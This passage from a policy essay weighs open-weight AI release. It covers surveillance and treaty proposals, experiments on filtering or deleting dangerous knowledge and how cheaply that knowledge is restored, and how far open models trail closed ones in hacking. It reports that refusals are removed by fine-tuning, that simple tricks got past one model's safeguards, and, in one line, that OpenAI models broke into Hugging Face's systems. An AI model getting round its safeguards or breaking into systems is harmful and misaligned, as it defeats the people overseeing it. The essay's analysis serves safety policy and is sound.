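If nobody reacts until it is too late, Mowshowitz expects that either humans will lose control to AI or the people who keep control will impose it on everyone else. The second outcome would mean "some portion of a panopticon" at best and an authoritarian dystopia at worst. He concludes that not releasing the model "would have kept everyone a lot more free".

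The first step is true of present open models. The second is much less certain, because Mowshowitz asserts without explanation that hardening defences will stop working past some point. Scher and colleagues offer part of an explanation, which is that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may permanently favour the attacker. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have better tools for a while.

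How much surveillance this would require depends on what else an attacker needs. Someone who wants to make a virus may have to order DNA, so governments could rely largely on the screening of orders that Greenblatt favours, which is far less intrusive than watching everyone with a computer. An attacker who needs only a computer and an internet connection gives governments fewer places to check, but defenders can at least repair the vulnerable software.

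Governments might also respond to the first serious attack by banning further releases, as Alexander expects. A ban would restrict freedom far less than a panopticon, provided the models already released were not too dangerous to leave in circulation. Mowshowitz expects smaller disasters to come first unless progress is very sudden. Those would give governments a chance to stop at a ban, but he fears that they won't act until something catastrophic happens.

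Any controls on the use of existing models could begin with data centres and cloud companies, since the largest models need expensive hardware. This protection would probably not last. Meta's Muse Spark Open already runs on a pair of desktop computers, and Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers will eventually become dangerous if algorithms keep improving. They don't know whether anyone could monitor those computers, and they think it would be morally wrong to try.

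Keeping a model private preserves freedom only if nobody else publishes an equivalent. Mowshowitz allows for this when he advises people who think release is inevitable to prepare for the consequences. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restrictions alone push users towards sources that are harder to see and govern. Governments may also want pervasive surveillance for their own reasons, and they could use closed models for it. *Gradual Disempowerment* expects AI to make surveillance cheaper and more accurate, perhaps to the point where a state can predict unrest and shut it down before it has any effect.

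Even so, Mowshowitz is right that it takes less intrusion to stop a few companies from publishing a model than to control what millions of people do with it afterwards. His argument is persuasive for a model that could help one person kill many people using things that are hard to track, but weak for a model that mostly helps people break into poorly maintained websites. Where the argument applies, it should worry people who support open weights out of fear of tyranny, because a surveillance system built to catch terrorists would be very useful to someone planning a coup.

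Alexander takes the value of freedom seriously, but he thinks people could enter a future of very capable AI as free citizens without open weights, though the other ways to do so are "fewer and harder". This is one reason he gives supporters of open weights a chance to prove him wrong. It also means that anyone who opposes releases should explain what would protect people from the companies instead.

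### Who would govern under MIRI's treaty

MIRI would deal with both dangers by preventing anyone from building superintelligence, but someone has to run the system that does this. Scher and colleagues' draft gives that job to an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China. According to MIRI's summary, membership may never expand beyond those two.

The council would set policy, approve short-notice inspections and appoint the director of a technical body that does the daily work. It could invite other countries to join its discussions, but they would have no vote. A training run large enough to need monitoring would require the approval of both American and Chinese inspectors on site. The technical body would also decide which AI research to prohibit and would keep the details of its tests on new models secret by default. Countries that stayed outside the treaty would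 lose access to advanced AI chips, and the treaty would permit cyber or military attacks, as a last resort, on facilities used in attempts to build superintelligence.

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would concentrate power over AI development. They concede that governments could abuse parts of the plan, including the tracking of researchers, and suggest limiting this risk with narrow legal powers, multilateral controls and transparency. But they argue that the present course is much worse. They think that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would control the most powerful technology in the world. The treaty would prevent that and give governments time to work out who should control such a system.

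The comparison depends on superintelligence being fairly close. If it is, a council that can only forbid things is less frightening than a company that could do almost anything. If it is decades away, the treaty would create substantial new powers now to prevent a concentration of power that might never have occurred. The reply also assumes that the company could control what it built, which MIRI doubts. If it couldn't, the treaty would be preventing a takeover by the AI, and the question of which people held power would hardly arise.

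The council's rules protect its members more than they protect anyone else. Each member can veto the technical body's decisions, and the council can act only by consensus, so neither the United States nor China could turn the system against the other. Nothing similar protects a third country, or an American or Chinese citizen whose government misuses its new authority. The rules also make the limits hard to relax, because one member could block any change indefinitely. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but during that time the council could take steps to ensure that the departing member didn't keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence.

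Much of this could be changed without weakening the ban. The drafters say they have deliberately taken no position on which countries would eventually sit on the council, although they want to keep it small so that it can act quickly. A larger council, independent courts and published test results would address some of the objections, but they would slow decisions and might reveal dangerous capabilities. The treaty would still let governments use existing AI systems, including for surveillance, so part of the problem would remain.

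### Structured access, delayed release and public institutions

Structured access could provide much of the research benefit of open weights without publishing them. Mowshowitz supports Neil Chowdhury's version, in which researchers get "white-box" access, meaning they can examine a model's internal workings. He warns against giving researchers download links, as Meta did with the first LLaMA before it leaked. Researchers could instead work on the company's machines or in a secure facility, though any additional access carries some risk of a leak.

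How well structured access checks the companies' power depends on the rules about who gets it. Asawa and Gonzalez complain that companies now decide which outsiders may study their models, what they may look at, how much they may publish and when the access ends. A company with something to hide could turn away the researchers most likely to find it. If an independent body chose the researchers and guaranteed their right to publish, the researchers could look for secret loyalties in the models and tell legislators what the strongest internal models can do. That would protect against a coup better than publishing an older model would, but it wouldn't help a business that wants to stop depending on its supplier.

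Delayed release gives some of that independence back later. Defenders get the model first, use it to fix what they can, and then everyone gets it. Commey calculates the chance that a typical defender finishes before either an adversary finds a substitute or the public release arrives. If defenders finish at rate μ, adversaries find substitutes at rate λ, and the head start lasts τ years, the chance is:

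μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With Commey's baseline rates of 2.5 for defenders and 0.95 for adversaries, a six-month head start works about 60% of the time. With slow defenders (0.5) and fast adversaries (4), a one-year head start works only 11% of the time, and waiting longer adds almost nothing. A company's announcement of a long delay therefore doesn't show that the delay will protect anyone.

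Commey also compared this policy with permanent control and with two kinds of immediate release, one with removable safeguards and one with minimal safeguards. In the baseline, a delay of 1.72 years did slightly better than immediate release with removable safeguards, and much better than permanent control. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with removable safeguards did best in 43.6% of them, delayed release in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3% and immediate release with minimal safeguards in 6.8%.

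These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range of assumptions Commey allowed. Permanent control did best in only 7.7% of combinations when the ranges were narrow but in 32.3% when they were wide. Commey also included a cost for disasters that closed systems might cause, such as political capture or a breach at the provider. Permanent control did best in 25.8% of combinations when that cost was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 12.7% when it was in the highest. Concern about concentrated power therefore affected the ranking considerably but didn't rule out permanent control.

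Konwinski goes further and wants a research commons with enough resources to compete with AI companies. Asawa and Gonzalez similarly propose nonprofit institutions that would do frontier research, train independent experts and advise governments. They admit that the leading labs began with much the same ideals and changed because they needed so much money. To avoid the same outcome, they propose permanent support from governments, industry and philanthropists.

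Permanent funding would reduce the pressure to make a profit, but the funders could still threaten to withdraw it. A government funder might also expect first use of the institution's models, which would move power from companies to the state instead of spreading it. MIRI would object that a well-funded public lab working on more capable models would be another participant in the race MIRI wants to stop. A public institution that studied and audited models without training stronger ones would avoid most of these problems and fit well with structured access.

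### Which release policy follows from which fear

The table shows which policy makes sense for a given model under different beliefs. "Takeover risk" means the risk of takeover that publishing the model would add, and "abuse of power" means abuse by the companies or governments that would control it if its weights stayed private.

| | Abuse of power unlikely | Abuse of power likely |
|---|---|---|
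| **Takeover risk high** | Keep the weights private and give safety researchers structured access. A treaty run by two governments may be acceptable. | Don't build the model, and enforce this through a body with wide membership and outside scrutiny. If it already exists, keep the weights private under independent control. |
| **Takeover risk low** | Decide by misuse risk. Publish if it is small, otherwise delay or withhold. | Publish, after a head start for defenders if they can use one, unless the model could help people kill on a large scale. |

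Someone can expect an eventual AI takeover and still put today's models in the bottom row. Greenblatt does roughly this when he argues that releasing models too weak to take over might reduce the danger from later ones. As models improve, he would move towards the top row and stop tolerating open weights.

People who see danger both in publishing a model's weights and in leaving them with their owners are in the hardest position. A halt to development appeals most to them, but they also have the least reason to trust the governments that would enforce it.

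In the bottom right, the case for publishing depends on Mowshowitz being wrong about surveillance. If a release led to attacks that governments could prevent only by watching everyone, the release would give more power to the people it was meant to restrain. Before supporting such a release, someone who fears abuse of power should therefore want to know whether governments could stop the attacks with narrower controls, such as controls on companies that sell DNA.

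## Experiments on making released weights safer

Governments would have less to police after a release if the published model had never learned the dangerous abilities. Mowshowitz thinks nothing can make open frontier models safe, while Amodei thinks some training methods might help. Since 2025 several teams have run experiments that bear on this disagreement, mostly on models far smaller than frontier ones.

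Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its refusals. A developer deciding whether to publish the weights therefore needs to know what the model can do without refusals, and whether dangerous knowledge can be kept out of the weights altogether.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, a team there tried to make the larger version as dangerous as they could. Other developers had mostly reported how often their models refused harmful requests, which reveals little about a model that a downloader has altered. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played the role of a skilled attacker with good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own training methods, they removed the refusals,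 then trained one copy on biology, with web browser access, and another on hacking exercises.

They compared both copies with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in making known threats.

The biology copy improved substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing. The released model scored zero on long-form questions about creating biological threats because it wouldn't answer, while the fine-tuned copy beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. The copy scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work, but lower on the team's other biology tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that it did worse at finding errors in published laboratory procedures than the median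 expert, who scored 42%. On four more tests run by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the copy did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web access.

The hacking copy barely improved, and it scored 3 percentage points below o3 on professional-level hacking puzzles. The team also tested whether models could carry out an attack from start to finish on five simulated computer networks. Without hints, every model, including o3, failed on all five. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and abandoning promising approaches, rather than to a lack of hacking knowledge.

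OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High threshold in either field, even after this training. The team thought the release might add slightly to the biological capability of existing open models, and OpenAI released the model. Before the release, METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they marked as urgent.

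This is good evidence for accepting the release of one model, gpt-oss, in August 2025, but the margin of safety was probably not large. Less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Agent and, as a precaution, treated it as having High capability in biology. People have also had more than a year since the release to find better ways of training the same weights. The team used fairly simple software around the model and didn't combine it with other models. They also didn't put back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training, though they acknowledge that doing so might have achieved more than their own method. They did no special training for AI self-improvement because they considered gpt-oss far from dangerous in that area.

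The comparison with other open models is harder to interpret because the team fine-tuned only gpt-oss. The others might have scored higher with the same fine-tuning, so gpt-oss probably added less risk than the scores suggest. But Wallace and colleagues also accepted that small increases in risk accumulate, so developers should consider absolute risk as well. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call OpenAI's comparison a moving target and object that the company used its own framework without external oversight. The outside reviewers could advise on the method, but OpenAI alone decided whether the result was good enough.

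### Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

OpenAI had also tried mild filtering on gpt-oss, roughly halving the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without this reduction. They found little difference in biology, so the reduction seems to have had almost no effect.

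O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) filtered training data much more thoroughly in *Deep Ignorance*. The team, mainly from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, first published its results in August 2025. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text from which they had tried to remove anything related to dangerous biology.

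Their filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for terms from a list of dangerous-biology vocabulary and kept any document with fewer than two, which let through more than 90% of the text with very little computation. A small AI classifier then determined which of the remaining documents to remove. It could keep, for example, a notice that mentioned pathogens but only told people to cover their coughs. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed everything the word search had caught, about 8% of the documents.

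The team tested the models on questions about harmless biology as a stand-in for weapons knowledge. In one format, the filtered models did no better than chance. They matched the unfiltered model on general tests outside biology. They also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text on the removed subjects. Safeguards added to a finished model usually fail within a few hundred steps. Further training on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, so a hospital that fine-tuned such a model for its own work would be unlikely to make it dangerous by accident.

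In a University of Oxford (2025) press release, Stephen Casper said the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That claim is stronger than the experiments support. The filtered model did well on the same kind of question when the team gave it a passage containing the answer, and a model connected to a search engine could find such passages itself. The team countered this by adding circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing on forbidden subjects. But no defence they tried worked against someone who both trained the model further and supplied the documents.

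A filtered model might still be a poor research assistant, since it would have to identify the relevant documents and understand them. Human experts search technical literature better than beginners do, and the same may be true of models. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a survey of 16 unsolved problems, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of nobody who had tested this directly in large models. The answer matters a great deal for biological weapons, because much of the relevant science is published.

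### The cost of putting the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues didn't consider 10,000 training steps much of an obstacle in itself, since anyone equipped to run 100 steps can run thousands more. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such run would cost about $50, and that reversing the safeguard would take less than $100 of computing if the attacker already had suitable text. The true figure may be higher, because the filtered models still trailed the unfiltered one after 300 million tokens, according to *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum. Even ten times as much training would cost only about $500.

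Getting suitable text may be the harder part of restoring dangerous knowledge to a model. O'Brien's team thinks good material could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. The harmless dataset and tests the team used had cost their makers more than $200,000.

This obstacle largely disappears when the data is public. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, and biologists use them to make predictions, such as how a mutation will affect a virus. Developers usually publish the weights. Maiwald's team, which included researchers from the AI Security Institute, trained versions of these models with and without data on viral proteins. The filtered models were worse at tasks involving viral proteins and about as good at other tasks. Training them on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest model, with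 3 billion parameters, this took 12 to 20 hours on a single H100 chip, cost at most $79, and required less than 0.5% of the computation of the original training.

Other teams have made filtering more effective. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, so an article about farming could stay in the training data without its clause about salmonella. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had a weaker effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. Restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as much text as undoing a leading method of "unlearning",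 which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they ran one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. At about 1 billion parameters, undoing this took 20 times as much medical text as undoing filtering alone, and the advantage had grown with each increase in model size. That was still only 2.1 million tokens, roughly the length of 20 books. The gap between this figure and O'Brien's 300 million tokens may be partly because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical papers, which may recover sooner than its ability to answer exam questions.

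It is unclear whether the obstacle would grow or shrink for a frontier model. Maiwald and colleagues found that the further training needed to recover increased with model size, even as a share of the original training. Rathi and Radford found that this share fell as models got larger.

An attacker can also use a model that someone else has altered. Özcan and colleagues report that Hugging Face hosts thousands of altered open models with their safeguards removed, and that hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss have appeared. Someone who restored a model's dangerous knowledge could share it too. A barrier that stops nearly every amateur would then protect the public only until one skilled person got past it and published the result. Hosting sites could take such copies down, but Casper and colleagues note that the sites struggle to identify models that break their rules. The risk of sharing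 supports blanket opposition more than the ease of any single attack does.

The experiments support a narrower claim, that filtering would delay misuse and deter people with little skill or money. Greenblatt's guess that filtering might cut deaths to a half or a third is compatible with that, but none of these teams measured deaths or anything close to them.

### Modules that a developer can delete

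Even when filtering works, it has a commercial cost, because it withholds the same knowledge from vaccine laboratories as from terrorists. In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei pointed to research by the company and AE Studio that might avoid this cost.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave every layer of a model a small group of extra neurons, or module, for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, it can use its general knowledge to make predictions, but the training procedure often freezes everything except the virology module, so most of the learning happens there. The developer can later delete the module, which removes most of the virology knowledge.

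The team built an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as never training on its subject. General performance hardly changed, and the deleted knowledge was about as hard to restore as knowledge filtered out of the training data. Because each of the four modules can be present or absent, one training run produces 16 versions of the model. The method also worked better than filtering when the team removed the labels from half the training data, which matters because no developer can label the whole web correctly.

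The method worked in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Deleting the virology module removed more virology knowledge from larger models, relative to an ordinary model of the same size. But the larger models still retained more of this knowledge than the smaller ones, so a very large model might remain dangerous without the module.

A developer could sell the complete model to vetted laboratories and publish a copy without the sensitive modules. It would have to delete them before release, because downloaders could switch on any that remained. This gives companies a better reason to protect open models than filtering does, since they keep a full version to sell. Amodei claimed only that such methods may be promising, which seems fair. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that the company hasn't applied the method to any of its Claude models.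 The team measured only how well the models predicted text, and hasn't yet worked out how to train a modular model to follow instructions.

| Study | Safeguard | Largest model | What it took to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Filtering documents on dangerous biology | 6.9 billion parameters | Around 300 million tokens or more |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Filtering viral proteins | 3 billion | Under $80 of computing |
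| Rathi and Radford | Filtering medical words and phrases | 1.8 billion | 13 times as much text as unlearning |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Filtering and suppressing medicine | 1 billion | 2.1 million tokens, 20 times as much as filtering alone |
| Roland and colleagues | Deleting modules | 5 billion | About as much as filtering |

Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the largest model in the table. A frontier model might reconstruct the missing knowledge from related science that the filter left in, and nobody has published a test of this on a model close to K3's size.

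### Hacking skill and bad behaviour

Most customers never need advanced virology, but many pay for AI mainly because it can program. Finding a software flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) uses coding as its example of a capability that attackers could use but that is too valuable to remove. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive hacking from defensive security as an open question, and Anthropic accepts that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

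The gpt-oss study gives some reason for pessimism. Training on hacking exercises barely improved the model's hacking, because its failures were mostly in planning, using tools and persisting with a task. A model that gets better at these through ordinary software work will probably get better at hacking too, whether or not its training data included hacking manuals. Roland's team confined cybersecurity text to a module, but predicting the next word of a security article is a poor test of whether a model can break into a network. K3's apparent weakness in hacking suggests that a model can, to some extent, be good at software work without being as good at hacking, though fine-tuning might close the gap.

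Harmless and dangerous knowledge overlap to some extent even in biology. When Maiwald and colleagues trained a filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, it regained part of its lost ability to predict the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The overlap must be far greater in programming, where nearly all the useful training data is relevant to both attack and defence.

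So someone who mainly fears engineered pandemics could reasonably make thorough filtering a condition of release. Filtering does little to prevent cyberattacks, so someone who mainly fears those would have to rely instead on a capability threshold or on giving defenders a head start.

Filtering does even less about loss of control, which depends on a model's behaviour as well as its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on text filtered for toxic and other harmful content did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies. The Effective Altruism Forum explainer describes a study that instead added more documents about well-behaved AI to the training data, which reduced misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. The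 effect weakened but persisted through the usual later stages of training. Adding such documents might make accidental misbehaviour less likely in an open model, but a downloader could presumably still train the model to misbehave.

### Getting every developer to use the safeguards

An attacker can choose whichever capable model has the weakest protection, so the public gains almost nothing from one company filtering its training data if a rival publishes an equally strong model without doing so. Özcan and colleagues report that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks of the gpt-oss release without presenting comparable tests. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model other than gpt-oss whose developer had reported trying to fine-tune it for harm before release.

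The survey's 22 authors include Dan Hendrycks, who comes close to opposing open frontier weights on principle, and a researcher at Hugging Face, which distributes them, so people who disagree about releases can evidently agree that safeguards need more research. The survey also recommends work on staged release, in which a developer might keep part of a model on its own servers and publish that part only after watching how people use the model. This would give the developer a chance to notice dangers that its tests had missed, though attackers may be able to reconstruct the withheld part.

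The mandatory testing that Amodei proposes could reveal that a developer had skipped the filtering, but only if the testers altered the model first, as OpenAI did. Testers who examined only the released version of gpt-oss would have recorded a score of zero on the questions about biological threats.

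## How far open models trail closed ones

The time available to prepare for a dangerous open model depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Recent estimates of this gap range from about three to ten months. Much of the variation comes from which test is used and how the gap is measured, so two people can quote very different figures without disagreeing about any particular model.

### Counting the months

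The basic formula, as yaroslavvb (2026) gives it in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, is:

gap = D − T

An open model's lag can be measured as the time between its release and the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as well on the same test. In June 2026, Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. By June, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had a score of 60. The lag in months doesn't measure how much closed models have improved since they reached the open model's level.

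The gap between open and closed models is smallest on the day an open model is released, then grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore averages the gap over every day in a period. For January to May 2026, it found an average gap of four months on its general index, which combines many benchmarks. Its earlier figure, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

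Epoch AI's estimate that open models trail closed ones by four months depends on a lenient test for catching up. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from resampled data and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model's main score had to be higher, the gap would be six months.

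Closed models also improve in jumps, so the measured lag depends on which closed model is used for comparison. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). The lag is eight months if counted from GPT-5 and five if counted from Gemini 3 Pro.

A model's release date can be ambiguous. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Google released its closed model Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October. The time defenders have to prepare runs from the day they can use the closed model to the day the open weights appear.

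### Why the tests disagree

Open models trail closed ones by less on public benchmarks than on private ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated LessWrong post, compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on the public ones and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. Epoch sees the same pattern and suspects that open developers tune their models more aggressively to public benchmarks, which it thinks may make its own estimate of the gap too low. In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is mostly impressed by Kimi K3 but notes some brittleness that looked to him like this kind of tuning.

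The gap also varies by subject. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, and found that it matched a closed model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 on hacking. It therefore trailed by about six months overall and about four on hacking. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models trailed by about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about half-assembled IKEA furniture.

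In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against judging every generation of models on one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. Once open and closed models both get nearly everything right on a test, it shows no gap between them, even if one is much more capable.

It isn't clear whether open models are catching up in general. Epoch's average gap rose slightly between its two periods, and according to the LessWrong post, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. In hacking, though, the best official evidence indicates that the gap has narrowed.

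### The AI Security Institute's tests of hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking abilities of leading models since 2023. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public comparison of open and closed models, came out in July 2026 and estimates that open models trail closed ones in hacking ability by 4 to 7 months. The gap was 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

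The lower end comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak encryption scheme. A technically minded beginner could do the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 would normally require a specialist with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier.

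The gap was longer on "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even at its release.

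AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long job. Either problem would hinder an attacker who left the model to work alone. But a skilled person could step in when the model got stuck, and the shorter gap might then be the better guide.

The evidence that the gap between open and closed models has narrowed comes from two open models from 2026 and from earlier tests that AISI did not publish in detail. The two ranges also overlap. It is reasonable to think the gap shrank, but a forecast based on that change would be unreliable. AISI declines to predict whether open models will reproduce the large jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

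The open models are more useful to attackers than their scores suggest because they cost less to run. A full-length attempt on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with V4 Pro. V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but this hardly hindered the testers, who asked again.

### Kimi K3 before its weights came out

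Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released its weights eleven days later. In between, outsiders could test the model while Moonshot could still decide against releasing the weights. AISI and CAISI jointly tested the model's hacking ability and published their results on 23 July.

UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested exploit development with ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model receives a description of a flaw, tries to build a working attack from it, and earns credit for each stage it reaches. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading US models scored 76.2%, according to The Decoder. K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which the attacker can run any code on the victim's machine. The best closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

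K3 did better at attacking The Last Ones, completing an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. It finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, which only four publicly released closed models had done before. The most reliable of those succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten.

If the success rate of one in ten is accurate, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Against a real company, the failed attempts might alert somebody, but the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built a way through it. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it a way in.

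K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the safeguards on the US models to measure their full ability, but members of the public can't switch them off. A criminal would be choosing between K3 and closed models that are more capable but monitored and inclined to refuse. The open model might already be more useful to that criminal, even though it is months behind.

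The assessment is preliminary. K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, and K3's place in their overall ranking depends on ExploitBench alone.

### GLM-5.3 and the months since August

GLM-5.3 overtook K3 within weeks, with about a ninth as many parameters. It scored 160 on Epoch's index of hacking ability, between GPT-5.4 (157, March) and GPT-5.5 (162, April). In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a lag of six to seven months.

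This looks longer than AISI's shorter estimate because Epoch counted back from October, while GLM-5.3 came out in August. The same scores would put GLM-5.3 four or five months behind at its release, much like GLM-5.2. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, add that some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

Anthropic's researchers were more alarmed. They had seen Mythos Preview build complete attacks without help in April, and in September their paper *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that openly available models could now do the same. In their simulations, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its description of the danger deserves some caution. But CAISI had also judged GLM-5.3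 the most capable open model for hacking, and tests by the security firm Irregular support that judgment. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, which was the firm's best result from an open model but still short of the leading models.

Mythos Preview scored 165 on Epoch's index, five points more than GLM-5.3. Mowshowitz had forecast that open models would match Mythos within about a year. By this measure they had nearly done so in a few months, and if Anthropic's account is right, they had already matched it.

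| Estimate | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General index, GLM-5.2 at release | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General index, daily average | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attacks | About 7 months, or more for V4 Pro |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking index, counted from October | 6 to 7 months |
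| *How far behind are open models?*, undated | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

### Models the companies keep to themselves

These figures compare models that have been released or that outsiders can at least test. Epoch notes that leading companies don't always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. The full gap is the gap between these models plus the time a company keeps a model to itself.

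The public gap, measured from a closed model's release, can shrink while the full gap, measured from the model's completion, grows. Suppose a company used to release each model a month after finishing it, and open models matched it seven months after release. If the company now waits five months to release a model, and open models match it five months after that, the public gap has fallen from seven months to five, while the full gap has risen from eight to ten.

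There are signs that AI companies are holding some models back from general release. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners in April, and the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July were internal. Greenblatt also thinks AI is already speeding up progress at the leading companies. A company that used its best model for research before selling it would get that speedup first.

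The public scores have also been rising faster. The top closed-model score on Epoch's general index rose from 150 in August 2025 to about 159 in April 2026, or 1.1 points a month. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had raised it to 174, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, a rate of more than two points a month. At the earlier rate, a model six months behind trailed by about 7 points. At the later rate, it would trail by about 13. The gap in ability could therefore grow even if open models stay the same number of months behind.

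This evidence is suggestive but indirect. A jump in public scores may mean that a company's research has sped up, or only that the company has released something it had been holding back, in which case the full gap would have shrunk.

### Warning time or a deadline

Alexander finds a gap of about six months fairly comforting, because aligned closed models could help prepare for the open ones in that time. For this argument, the gap should include the time before a closed model's release, since a company could use an aligned model for defence without selling it. Keeping the model secret for longer would give more time to prepare, provided the company used it for that purpose.

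The lag between closed and open models would give no extra time to a hospital's security staff if they aren't allowed to use the closed model to look for flaws. They can start preparing only when they get access, or at least when someone tells them what is coming.

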